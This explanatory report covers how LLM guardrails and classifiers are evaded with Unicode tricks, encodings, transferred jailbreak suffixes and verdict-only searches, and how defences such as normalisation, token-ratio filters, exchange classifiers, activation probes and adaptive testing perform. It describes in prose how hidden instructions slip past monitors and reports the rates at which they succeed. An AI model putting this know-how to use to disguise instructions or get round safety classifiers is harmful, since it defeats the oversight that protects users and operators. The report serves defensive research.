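No single step covers every row. Unicode's method for comparing look-alike strings combines the last two. RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable* describes how to apply NFD, delete ignorable characters, replace confusable ones and normalise again. The result is called a skeleton, and two strings with the same skeleton probably look alike. The documentation on MetaCPAN, an archive of Perl software, compares a skeleton to a hashcode and says it is not intended for display, storage or transmission.

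The order of the steps matters because NFKC and the confusables list sometimes convert the same character differently. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo gives the example of the long s ("ſ") found in old books. NFKC turns it into "s", while the list turns it into "f", so "liſt" becomes either "list" or "lift". An operator who wants readable text should run NFKC first, so that every "ſ" is already an "s" when the list is applied.

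Some alterations survive all three steps. The accents stay on "lîbrãry", and letters typed backwards are not reordered. Deleting a direction override leaves the letters in their stored, reversed order. A backspace also stays, because it is not default-ignorable, and so does the letter it was meant to erase.

In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) tested such cleaning with a tool that removes passwords, personal data and planted instructions from screen text before an AI assistant receives it. They disguised this material in eleven ways and counted how often it could no longer be recovered after cleaning. The tool succeeded 63.5% of the time on the disguises it was built to handle, compared with 20.1% for a simple pattern matcher without normalisation. It removed 65.0% of the items disguised with look-alike letters, 58.8% of those in full-width letters and 52.6% of those with zero-width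 characters, but only 8.7% of those with direction controls scattered through the text.

These figures measure redaction, not classification, and Negi and Beshane wrote both the tool and the test. The tool also has other rules that the simple matcher lacks, so normalisation may not explain the whole gap. But the results suggest that an operator shouldn't assume a cleaning step works just because the standard covers the character.

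Cleaning takes very little time. The whole tool took a median of about 34 microseconds per test screen, a tiny fraction of the time even a small guardrail needs.

### The same text for both models

An operator also has to decide which copy of the prompt to clean. Suppose the library's software can apply NFKC and delete tags. There are four possible arrangements:

| Guardrail receives | Underlying model receives | Instruction hidden in tags | Instruction in full-width letters |
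|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Raw text | Both receive it | Both receive the wide letters |
| Cleaned text | Raw text | Only the model receives it | Only the model receives the wide letters |
| Raw text | Cleaned text | Only the guardrail receives it | Only the guardrail receives the wide letters |
| Cleaned text | Cleaned text | Neither receives it | Both receive ordinary letters |

Cleaning only the guardrail's copy of the input is the worst arrangement for tag characters. The software removes them before the classifier sees the text but still passes them to the model. Training cannot help the classifier, because of the information loss described earlier.

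Cleaning only the model's copy is the worst arrangement for full-width letters, because the guardrail has to recognise the attack in unfamiliar characters while the model receives it in plain English. Only the last arrangement works well in both cases, so the operator should clean the text once, when it enters the system, and send the result to both models.

Later software can undo the cleaning. A web page can write a zero-width space as "&amp;#8203;", which contains only ordinary characters. If a program decodes the page after cleaning, the invisible character comes back. An agent that can run code might also open the original file and read the uncleaned text. And the provider of a closed model may normalise prompts itself, which would create the third arrangement without the operator's knowledge.

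An operator who needs to fit a long page into a 512-token window should normalise the page before splitting it. Any piece cut from normalised text is also normalised, but joining two normalised pieces can produce text that isn't, for instance when the second begins with a combining accent.

Cleaning the text before sending it to both the classifier and the LLM removes many of the characters that tokenizers treat differently. The two models may still not receive equivalent tokens, because their tokenizers differ.

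The guardrail can check a second version of the text, as long as it also checks the version the model receives. For example, it could classify both the shared text and its skeleton, and block the prompt if either scores too high. This would help with look-alike letters without sending the model a skeleton. But the classifier would have to run twice, and if each check blocks 1% of harmless prompts, together they could block up to 2%. A classifier trained on normal text may also make more mistakes on skeletons.

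### What cleaning does to ordinary writing

Deleting every ignorable character can change what a person wrote. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the Persian words for "a letter" (the kind sent by mail) and "names" differ in spelling only by a zero-width non-joiner. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner. In Sinhala, deleting the zero-width joiner from "Sri Lanka" changes the shape of the first word so much that the Consortium calls the result unacceptable.

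The same standard describes where these characters belong. Software can keep a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. In Indic scripts, it can keep a joiner or non-joiner after a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel. A non-joiner between two English letters meets neither condition, so software can delete it.

These rules reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Tamil needs such a character in only one specific case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without the character. The Unicode Consortium also wrote the rules for identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses, rather than whole prompts. The rules seem unlikely to change soon, because the Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) mentions only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text.

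Emoji lose information too. Without joiners, a family emoji splits into separate people. Without tags, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales all become the same black flag. Freytag and colleagues propose a definition of a misplaced tag that would spare these flags, because it exempts tags in a valid emoji sequence. A filter must check that the tags spell a recognised region code, because if it kept every tag after a black flag, an attacker could hide a whole message there.

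NFKC can change numbers. For example, "10²" becomes "102", and "1¼ hours" becomes "11⁄4 hours". The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to lowercasing, which is useful for some purposes but loses information. These changes matter more for a homework assistant than for a library's chat service.

Confusable mapping does the most damage to ordinary text. It replaces some of the Cyrillic letters in a Russian message with Latin ones, which breaks the words for both models. An operator could limit the mapping to words that mix Latin and Cyrillic. That would correct a single Cyrillic "а" in "library" and leave Russian sentences alone, but it would also alter names and brands that mix the scripts on purpose. It would also miss "асе", which looks like the English word "ace" but is entirely Cyrillic.

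Source code needs particular care. Normalisation doesn't change basic English letters, digits and punctuation, so most code passes through untouched. But a program may contain unusual characters on purpose, for example to test how it handles them. A coding agent that received a cleaned copy and saved it would change the program without telling anyone. Cleaning would also remove the hidden characters that a programmer had asked the assistant to find in a suspicious file.

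### Removing, rejecting and flagging

Because of these drawbacks, an operator may not want to remove every suspicious character. The operator can instead reject the whole message or flag it, which means leaving the text unchanged but recording what it contains in a log or reporting it to the classifier or a person.

Removal is appropriate for characters that have no legitimate use where they appear. The user can continue, and the model never receives the hidden text. But silent removal discards evidence, since a question about opening hours followed by 90 tag characters is almost certainly an attack. The software should record what it deletes, and could pass the number of deleted characters to the guardrail as a separate signal.

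Rejecting the input avoids having to guess what the user meant, but it can block people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a student who copies a paragraph from a document could unknowingly send dozens of invisible characters that its author put there. An error message would have to explain the problem and offer to remove the characters.

Flagging preserves the text, so it suits source code and mixed-script names. *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, by the developer rurban, describes a patch for the GCC compiler that computes a skeleton for each new name in a program. If a different name already has that skeleton, the compiler warns the programmer without changing the code. A flag stops an attack only if someone or something acts on it. The visible symbols that Freytag and colleagues propose wouldn't protect a language model on their own, because the model's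 input is the text, not what appears on the screen.

Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters before they reach the model. He advises targeting the patterns that encodings use, because deleting all zero-width characters would break Indic scripts and emoji. He also suggests flagging an agent's code that appears to decode hidden characters. This could catch a message that the filter missed, since the models that complied in his tests typically wrote such code, but it could also flag programmers who work with Unicode. Graves did not test any of these defences.

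A library could combine the three responses by keeping joiners where the script needs them, removing and recording misplaced tags and long runs of selectors, and flagging words that mix alphabets. A service that reads web pages for an agent could be stricter and reject a page with a long hidden message, because no user is waiting for that page to be accepted.

### Counting characters per token

A filter can also look for the effects of an alteration without knowing which characters caused it. A tokenizer has long tokens for common words but has to build unfamiliar text from short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, a paper from the software company JFrog, turn this into a simple measure:

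characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

In one example, 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech take 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. A threshold of 2.92 characters per token separates the original from the enciphered version.

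They tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways: binary, Base64 (which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols), a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and letters replaced with digits. Including the originals, there were about 120,000 prompts.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy on all prompts | Estimated false positive rate |
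|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is an estimate from their results for separate encodings. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for every encoding except reversed text, where it was 99.4%. Such different encodings are unlikely to produce the same number of misses, so the shared errors are probably ordinary prompts that the filter wrongly flagged. Each comparison used equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts, so a total error rate of 0.4% would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary ones, or about 80 a day on a service that receives 10,000 harmless prompts daily.

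The real rate could be higher. Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, although a single threshold can't overfit 120,000 prompts by much. A bigger concern is that none of the seven datasets seems to consist mainly of code. Programmers often paste web addresses, encryption keys and Base64 data into a chatbot, which all have few characters per token.

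The filter adds little computation because software has to tokenize a prompt anyway. It also separated ordinary from encoded text better than perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It could help detect ciphers, which nearly all the guardrails in Bassani and Sanchez's study missed.

The test did not include zero-width characters, homoglyphs, tag characters or variation selectors, and it did not involve an attacker who knew about the filter. A message written entirely in tag characters should be easy to catch if the tokenizer keeps them, since each one takes at least one token. Using a single homoglyph or replacing a few words with synonyms would hardly change the average.

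A short hidden message in a long prompt could also get through. Suppose an attacker adds twelve hidden characters to the 613-character speech, and each takes four tokens, as most variation selectors do in GPT-4's tokenizer. The prompt then has 625 characters and 176 tokens, or 3.6 characters per token, which is still above the threshold.

To catch mixed text, Zychlinski and Kainan propose applying the filter to every run of five tokens. They give an example but no error rate. False positives could be a serious problem because a long prompt contains many runs. If each run independently had a 1% chance of a false positive, a harmless prompt with 100 runs would have a 63% chance of triggering the filter.

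Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also look like encoded English to the filter because they have so few characters per token. The proposed solution adds GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single non-Latin character into several tokens. Converting each token back to text separately gives at least one character per token, so the total is higher than in the original text. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, so the ratio of converted characters to original characters is at least 2. For ordinary English, the ratio is exactly 1.

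This lets the filter recognise non-Latin text instead of treating it as a cipher. But GPT-2's tokenizer probably splits full-width letters and tags into several tokens too, so an attacker might use them to make an English prompt look like foreign text and get it past the filter. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised text in non-Latin scripts because they found no concrete evidence that such attacks succeed.

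### Prompt Guard 2 and its hardened tokenization

Meta built its defence against inserted spaces and broken-up words into its guardrail, Prompt Guard 2, by changing how the model tokenizes text. Chennabasappa and colleagues don't explain in detail how the new tokenization works.

The rise in recall mentioned earlier, from 21.2% to 97.5% on Meta's private English benchmark, was for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. The smaller one reached 88.7%. But Meta made three other changes at the same time:

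- **Scope:** The first version also tried to detect attempts to change an agent's goal, which caused too many false positives. The second looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques.
- **Data:** Meta added more harmless and hostile examples, including attacks that its testers had developed against earlier versions.
- **Training objective:** A new loss function penalises overconfident mistakes on harmless prompts, to reduce false positives on unfamiliar text.

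The appendix on Prompt Guard 2 attributes the improvement to the new loss function and reports no separate test of the tokenization. Another result suggests that tokenization was not the main cause. The larger model's AUC on the English benchmark fell slightly, from .987 to .98, even as recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 76 percentage points, so the second version is not better at every threshold. It mainly gives fewer harmless prompts very high scores, which is what the new loss function was meant to do.

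The benchmark contains kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data, but its description doesn't mention altered characters. The AgentDojo test used only one type of injection. Chennabasappa and colleagues list zero-width text in a PDF among the threats that Prompt Guard should detect, but they report no detection rate for it. The 97.5% figure is therefore not evidence that the new tokenization resists character injection.

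A direct test would run the same trained model with the old and new tokenization on the same hostile and harmless prompts, with and without altered characters. Meta could do this easily, and outside researchers could at least compare the two published versions on text with spaces inserted between the letters.

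## Designing for an attacker who holds a similar model

Anyone who can download Prompt Guard 2 to test its tokenization can also use it to rehearse attacks on a closed guardrail. There is a simple argument that operators of closed guardrails should plan for this:

1. Some open guardrails resemble closed ones closely enough for attacks to transfer.
2. An attacker who has prepared an attack on an open guardrail needs few queries to the closed one.
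3. The operator can hide the closed guardrail's weights and scores and limit queries to it, but can't stop people from studying open ones.

If all three premises are true, hiding the weights and scores and limiting queries is not enough.

### How well the premises hold

Attacks developed on one model transfer to some models and not others. The word rankings that Hackett and colleagues borrowed from ProtectAI v2 helped only modestly against Prompt Shields. Attacks on LLMs also transfer unevenly. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, took suffixes optimised with GCG on open models and made up to 15 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 99 of the requests, compared with 56 without a suffix. GPT-4o complied with 15 instead of 7, and Claude Sonnet 4 with 2 instead of 5.

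The second premise holds for finished prompts but not for borrowed rankings. Many finished prompts fail to transfer, but an attacker can prepare a large number of them. If each had an independent 5% chance of transferring, sending 20 would give a 64% chance that at least one got through.

The third premise is the safest to assume, because the weights of Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are public and nobody can withdraw them. It matters less for a closed guardrail that works differently from every open one.

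Evidence that doesn't depend on transfer also supports this conclusion. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI using only the classifiers' verdicts. The attack took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and set off many flags, so they recommend monitoring queries in batches. Hiding weights and scores therefore didn't stop a determined attacker, but it made the attack slow and easy to notice.

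### What secrecy and openness each gain

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate what a defender loses by revealing only whether an image classifier has been hardened against attack. The table shows how often one of their nine attacks caused errors in ImageNet classifiers.

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

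A defender who announces a hardened target should expect the attacker to choose a hardened surrogate, which produces an error rate of 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret and uses an ordinary target at random 21.53% of the time can lower the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, to about 36.07%, whichever surrogate the attacker chooses. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of nine attacks and two image sets, by 0.02 to 1.04 points.

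Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. They measured a very small loss of security, but the disclosure they tested was also small. Publishing a guardrail's weights reveals far more, because the attacker can then compute gradients on the target itself.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct measurement for language models. It reports an attack on MELON, a defence for agents that relies partly on secrecy. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden one. If both runs lead to the same action, the instruction probably came from a web page or document rather than the user. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore prevented about a fifth of the successes, which is useful but far from sufficient.

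The main argument for openness is that outsiders can test the guardrail. Young left commercial services out of his study because their terms restrict adversarial testing, which helps explain why so much of the public evidence is about open models. Chennabasappa and colleagues compare Meta's open guardrail system to Snort and YARA, open security tools that outsiders write detection rules for.

Releasing a classifier openly seems to speed up finding flaws more reliably than fixing them. The spacing attack on the first Prompt Guard became public within a week of the model's release, but Meta's paper on the version with a fix is dated nine months later.

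Developers can also get outside testing without publishing weights. Anthropic keeps its classifiers closed but pays people to attack them, and has had government institutes test them. The company behind *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* released the weights but kept the training data and test code private. Outsiders can attack that model freely but can't fully check its published scores.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883. An operator who follows it can still keep the weights secret, but the system should be safe without that secrecy.

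### Withholding scores and limiting queries

Withholding the classifier's scores makes it harder for an attacker to rank words by importance or notice small improvements. It doesn't help against character injection, which needs no scores, or against a prompt that the attacker has already refined on a surrogate model.

The drawback is that customers can't set a threshold to suit their own users. A provider could offer strict, medium and loose settings, but an attacker who can switch between them learns roughly how high a prompt scores.

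Query limits are a defense against long searches. Davies and colleagues ran their searches on accounts exempt from bans, and say that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after so many flags. But an attacker may spread the queries over many accounts, so the provider has to count each account's queries and look for similar prompts across accounts. Limits also inconvenience legitimate heavy users, including security testers, whose traffic looks much like an attack.

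A limit on the attacker's account doesn't apply to an injection planted in a web page, because the victim's agent submits the text to the guardrail. The attacker needs an account only to test the injection beforehand.

### Combining guardrails with different base models

Two guardrails with different base models and tokenizers are less likely to miss the same prompt. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, and 10% do when they miss exactly the same attacks. Transfer of attacks between guardrails suggests that their errors are not independent, so the real figure will usually be between 1% and 10%.

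Luo and Han tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found no single best defence. They report that well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. These combinations included input guards, changes to the prompt and output guards. The attacks came from earlier research, so the results don't show how well the combinations would withstand an attack designed specifically to defeat them.

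Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for the defences they tested, and their attacks still got through several guardrails combined. They conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem. Stacking also takes more computing, and the system blocks every harmless prompt that any of the guardrails wrongly flags.

An operator could instead pick one of several guardrails at random for each prompt, as in the game with hardened and ordinary classifiers. This takes less compute than running them all, but an attacker who can resubmit a prompt may keep trying until the operator's random choice lands on a guardrail that misses it.

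### Training on altered text

Training on altered text addresses fragmentation and training gaps. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data included altered versions of both harmful and harmless examples, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat every odd-looking prompt as an attack. The table shows its results on Russian prompts. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe ones.

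| | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.952 | 0.866 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 4.1% | 12.3% |

The rates of missed attacks and blocked harmless prompts both rose to between two and three times their original levels, even though the model had trained on most of these alterations. The developers added training data six times and changed the training objective once. Versions that caught more altered attacks also tended to block more altered harmless prompts. All the versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger model might do better.

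One mistake during development shows how narrowly such training can work. Some altered prompts imitated text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The program that altered the training data replaced a few Cyrillic letters differently from the one that altered the test data, and the model missed 67.5% of the harmful test prompts. After the developers matched the two programs and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. The rebalancing may explain part of the improvement, but the early model had not learned to read wrong-layout text in general.

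High scores on altered text may also give false confidence. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, trained three small encoders to sort prompts into four classes: clean prompts, prompts with an instruction added at the start, prompts with one added at the end, and prompts disguised with homoglyphs, zero-width characters and other noise. All three had F1 scores of about 0.99. In one encoder, the embeddings of clean and disguised prompts were 24.34 apart on average, but the closest pair was only 1.02 apart, less than the average of 1.71 between two clean prompts.

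They conclude that the detectors are fragile, since a small change might move some disguised prompts into the clean group. The evidence for this is limited because they didn't try to move any prompt across the boundary. A minimum over so many pairs can also depend on a single odd example, possibly one of the 0.7% of prompts that the encoder misclassified. And because they applied the disguises at random to sentences built from templates, a few "disguised" prompts may have been almost clean. Still, an F1 score measures only whether prompts are labelled correctly, not how close the correctly labelled ones are to being misclassified.

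Nasr and colleagues tested three underlying models that had been trained to resist known attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had let through 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but 96% of the new attacks succeeded against it. They think training helps substantially only if the developer keeps generating new attacks against the current model as it learns. This takes much more computing, and it protects only against the kinds of attack the search can produce. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Unit 42, the research lab of the security company Palo Alto Networks, claims that retraining on the output of its own attack tool can cut that tool's success rate from about 99% to near zero.

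### Checking the reply

A check on the reply can catch a harmful request that the input guardrail missed for any reason, because the model may answer a disguised request in plain words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply as the model generates it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

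*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the system's successor, reports that the earlier system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Further testing also found that attackers could get around the earlier system by scattering a request in pieces through a longer text, or by having the model reply in code words that meant nothing without the prompt.

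These disguises also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Disguising text to evade a classifier can therefore make the model much less useful to the attacker, though the size of this effect varies a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the reply together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage screens for sensitive topics, such as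 biology, rather than signs of a jailbreak.

Output checks also block some safe replies. On a reserved test set, HiveTraceGuard-Pro blocked 40 of 71 safe replies, most likely because the replies continued a jailbreak's role-play without containing anything harmful. It blocked only 4.3% of safe replies on its developers' main test set.

### Reading the underlying model's activations

In the newest version of Anthropic's system, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the underlying model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. At token t, the probe computes:

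score = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is the logistic function. During training, the probe averages the value inside the brackets over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token can't trigger a flag.

A probe avoids the mismatch between tokenizers because it works from the same tokens as the underlying model. No separate preprocessing step can delete a hidden message from the probe's input while leaving it in the model's. If the model decodes the message, its activations may reveal that it has done so, although Cunningham and colleagues don't report a test on character injection. An attacker has no exact copy of the probe's input to practise on unless the underlying model is open.

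The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. Errors also overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier reduced successful attacks more than combining two classifiers.

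In the full system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final value, before conversion to a score between 0 and 1, is:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The table compares four Anthropic systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

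| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four, so finding only one could be partly luck. The three newer systems together had eight in nearly a million queries, which is better evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. Between tests, Anthropic also changed the underlying models and, for some systems, the rewards and the questions.

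In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, no tester found an attack that made the newest system answer all eight questions in detail. No tester in Anthropic's reward programme found such an attack on the third system either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Probes have limitations that the table doesn't show. Only whoever runs a model can read its activations, so customers of a closed model can't add a probe. The developer also has to train a new probe for each model. The low refusal rates come from classifiers for a few dangerous subjects that most people never ask about. A probe for prompt injections in general would have to classify many more borderline cases.

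### Limiting what an agent can do

Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the harm from an injection that every classifier missed. The travel agent in Meta's example can request any web address, so a planted instruction could make it send the user's chat history to the attacker's site. If the operator allows only the booking sites the agent needs, that request fails, however the attacker disguised the instruction. But the agent then can't use a new hotel's site until someone approves it.

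Some injections contain nothing that a classifier could reasonably flag. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one that got past ProtectAI's detector read like an office policy, telling the agent to delete a certain file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A guardrail that blocked such text would also block many real office notes. Requiring the user to confirm every deletion would probably stop the attack, but users who have to confirm many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

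Meta's system mostly checks what an agent does instead of restricting its permissions. Besides the model that checks the agent's reasoning, it includes CodeShield, which scans the agent's code for security flaws in eight programming languages. CodeShield can reject unsafe code even when there was no attack, such as when the agent copied an insecure example, but it finds only the flaws that its rules describe.

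Neither approach does much about a jailbreak whose whole purpose is to get a harmful answer, since the text itself does the damage.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A fixed set of attacks mainly tests a guardrail against attacks its developers may already have seen. In an adaptive evaluation, testers design attacks for the particular defence. They run a batch on the defended system, keep the most promising attacks and use the results to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues did this using four methods: gradients, an LLM trained to write better attacks, a genetic search, and an online competition with more than 500 people.

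The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the PIGuard detector. Unlike most evasion rates, these figures appear to measure end-to-end success, because the attack also had to work on the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Prompt Guard's result differs greatly from the 2.76% average for the eight word-changing methods. The older test used an earlier version of Prompt Guard and changed only a few words of existing injections, while the adaptive search could write new ones. The search also received the detectors' confidence scores, so its success rates may overstate how often an attacker who sees only verdicts would succeed. But human competitors often did better than the search with less information. On a subset of the tests, the competitors together succeeded in every case, while the search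 succeeded in 69%.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. An operator needs to know both, since a guardrail that takes days to evade may be good enough for a library's chat service but not for a system that handles payments.

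### What a sound test includes

Testers should report the guardrail's misses on unaltered prompts and the end-to-end success of altered ones. Automated judges can misjudge whether a model has complied, so Nasr and colleagues also checked their successful attacks by hand.

A reported success rate has to include the number of attempts. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to Vicuna, an older open model. It complied with 58 of them at least once in 5 attempts, and with 98 at least once in 80 attempts. They recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and counting a request as successful if any attempt works.

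An evaluation should report false positives separately for each language that the users write, with and without altered characters. HiveTraceGuard-Pro blocked 1.6% of unaltered harmless requests in its main Russian test and 15.9% in an English test. The tests differ in more than language, but a combined average would hide the higher English rate from an operator with mostly English-speaking users. For Persian or Hindi, the harmless test messages should include the invisible joiners that those languages need.

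Some of the attacks should be of kinds the developers didn't use in training. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% of one set of Russian prompt injections, but at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with its training data. It did worst on harmful requests rewritten in informal language, a kind of attack its training didn't include, and missed 30.7% of them.

Young tested the same problem by writing 145 new prompts, most of them harmful requests framed as business or research questions. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The model may have been trained on the public prompts, but Young says he can't prove that, and the new prompts were also a different kind of attack. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, much too small to explain the drop.

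The two sets also contained different shares of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300 in the public set and 10 of 145 in the new one. This matters little for Qwen3Guard, which, by Young's totals, must have caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. But it explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's drop from 51.1% to 24.8%. That model caught only about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it wasn't clearly worse at detecting the new attacks. It scored higher on the public set mainly because a larger share of those prompts were harmless and it correctly allowed them.

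Some of Young's new prompts may not warrant blocking. One of his published examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a company's staff could reasonably ask. A test like this needs prompts that are new to the guardrail and labels that the operator agrees with.

Testers should measure transfer with several surrogates, including some that share the target's base model, some that don't, and some that have been hardened. Relying on one kind can make a guardrail look much safer than it is. In image tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the best attack built on an ordinary surrogate raised hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers' error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best one built on a hardened surrogate raised it by 17.19.
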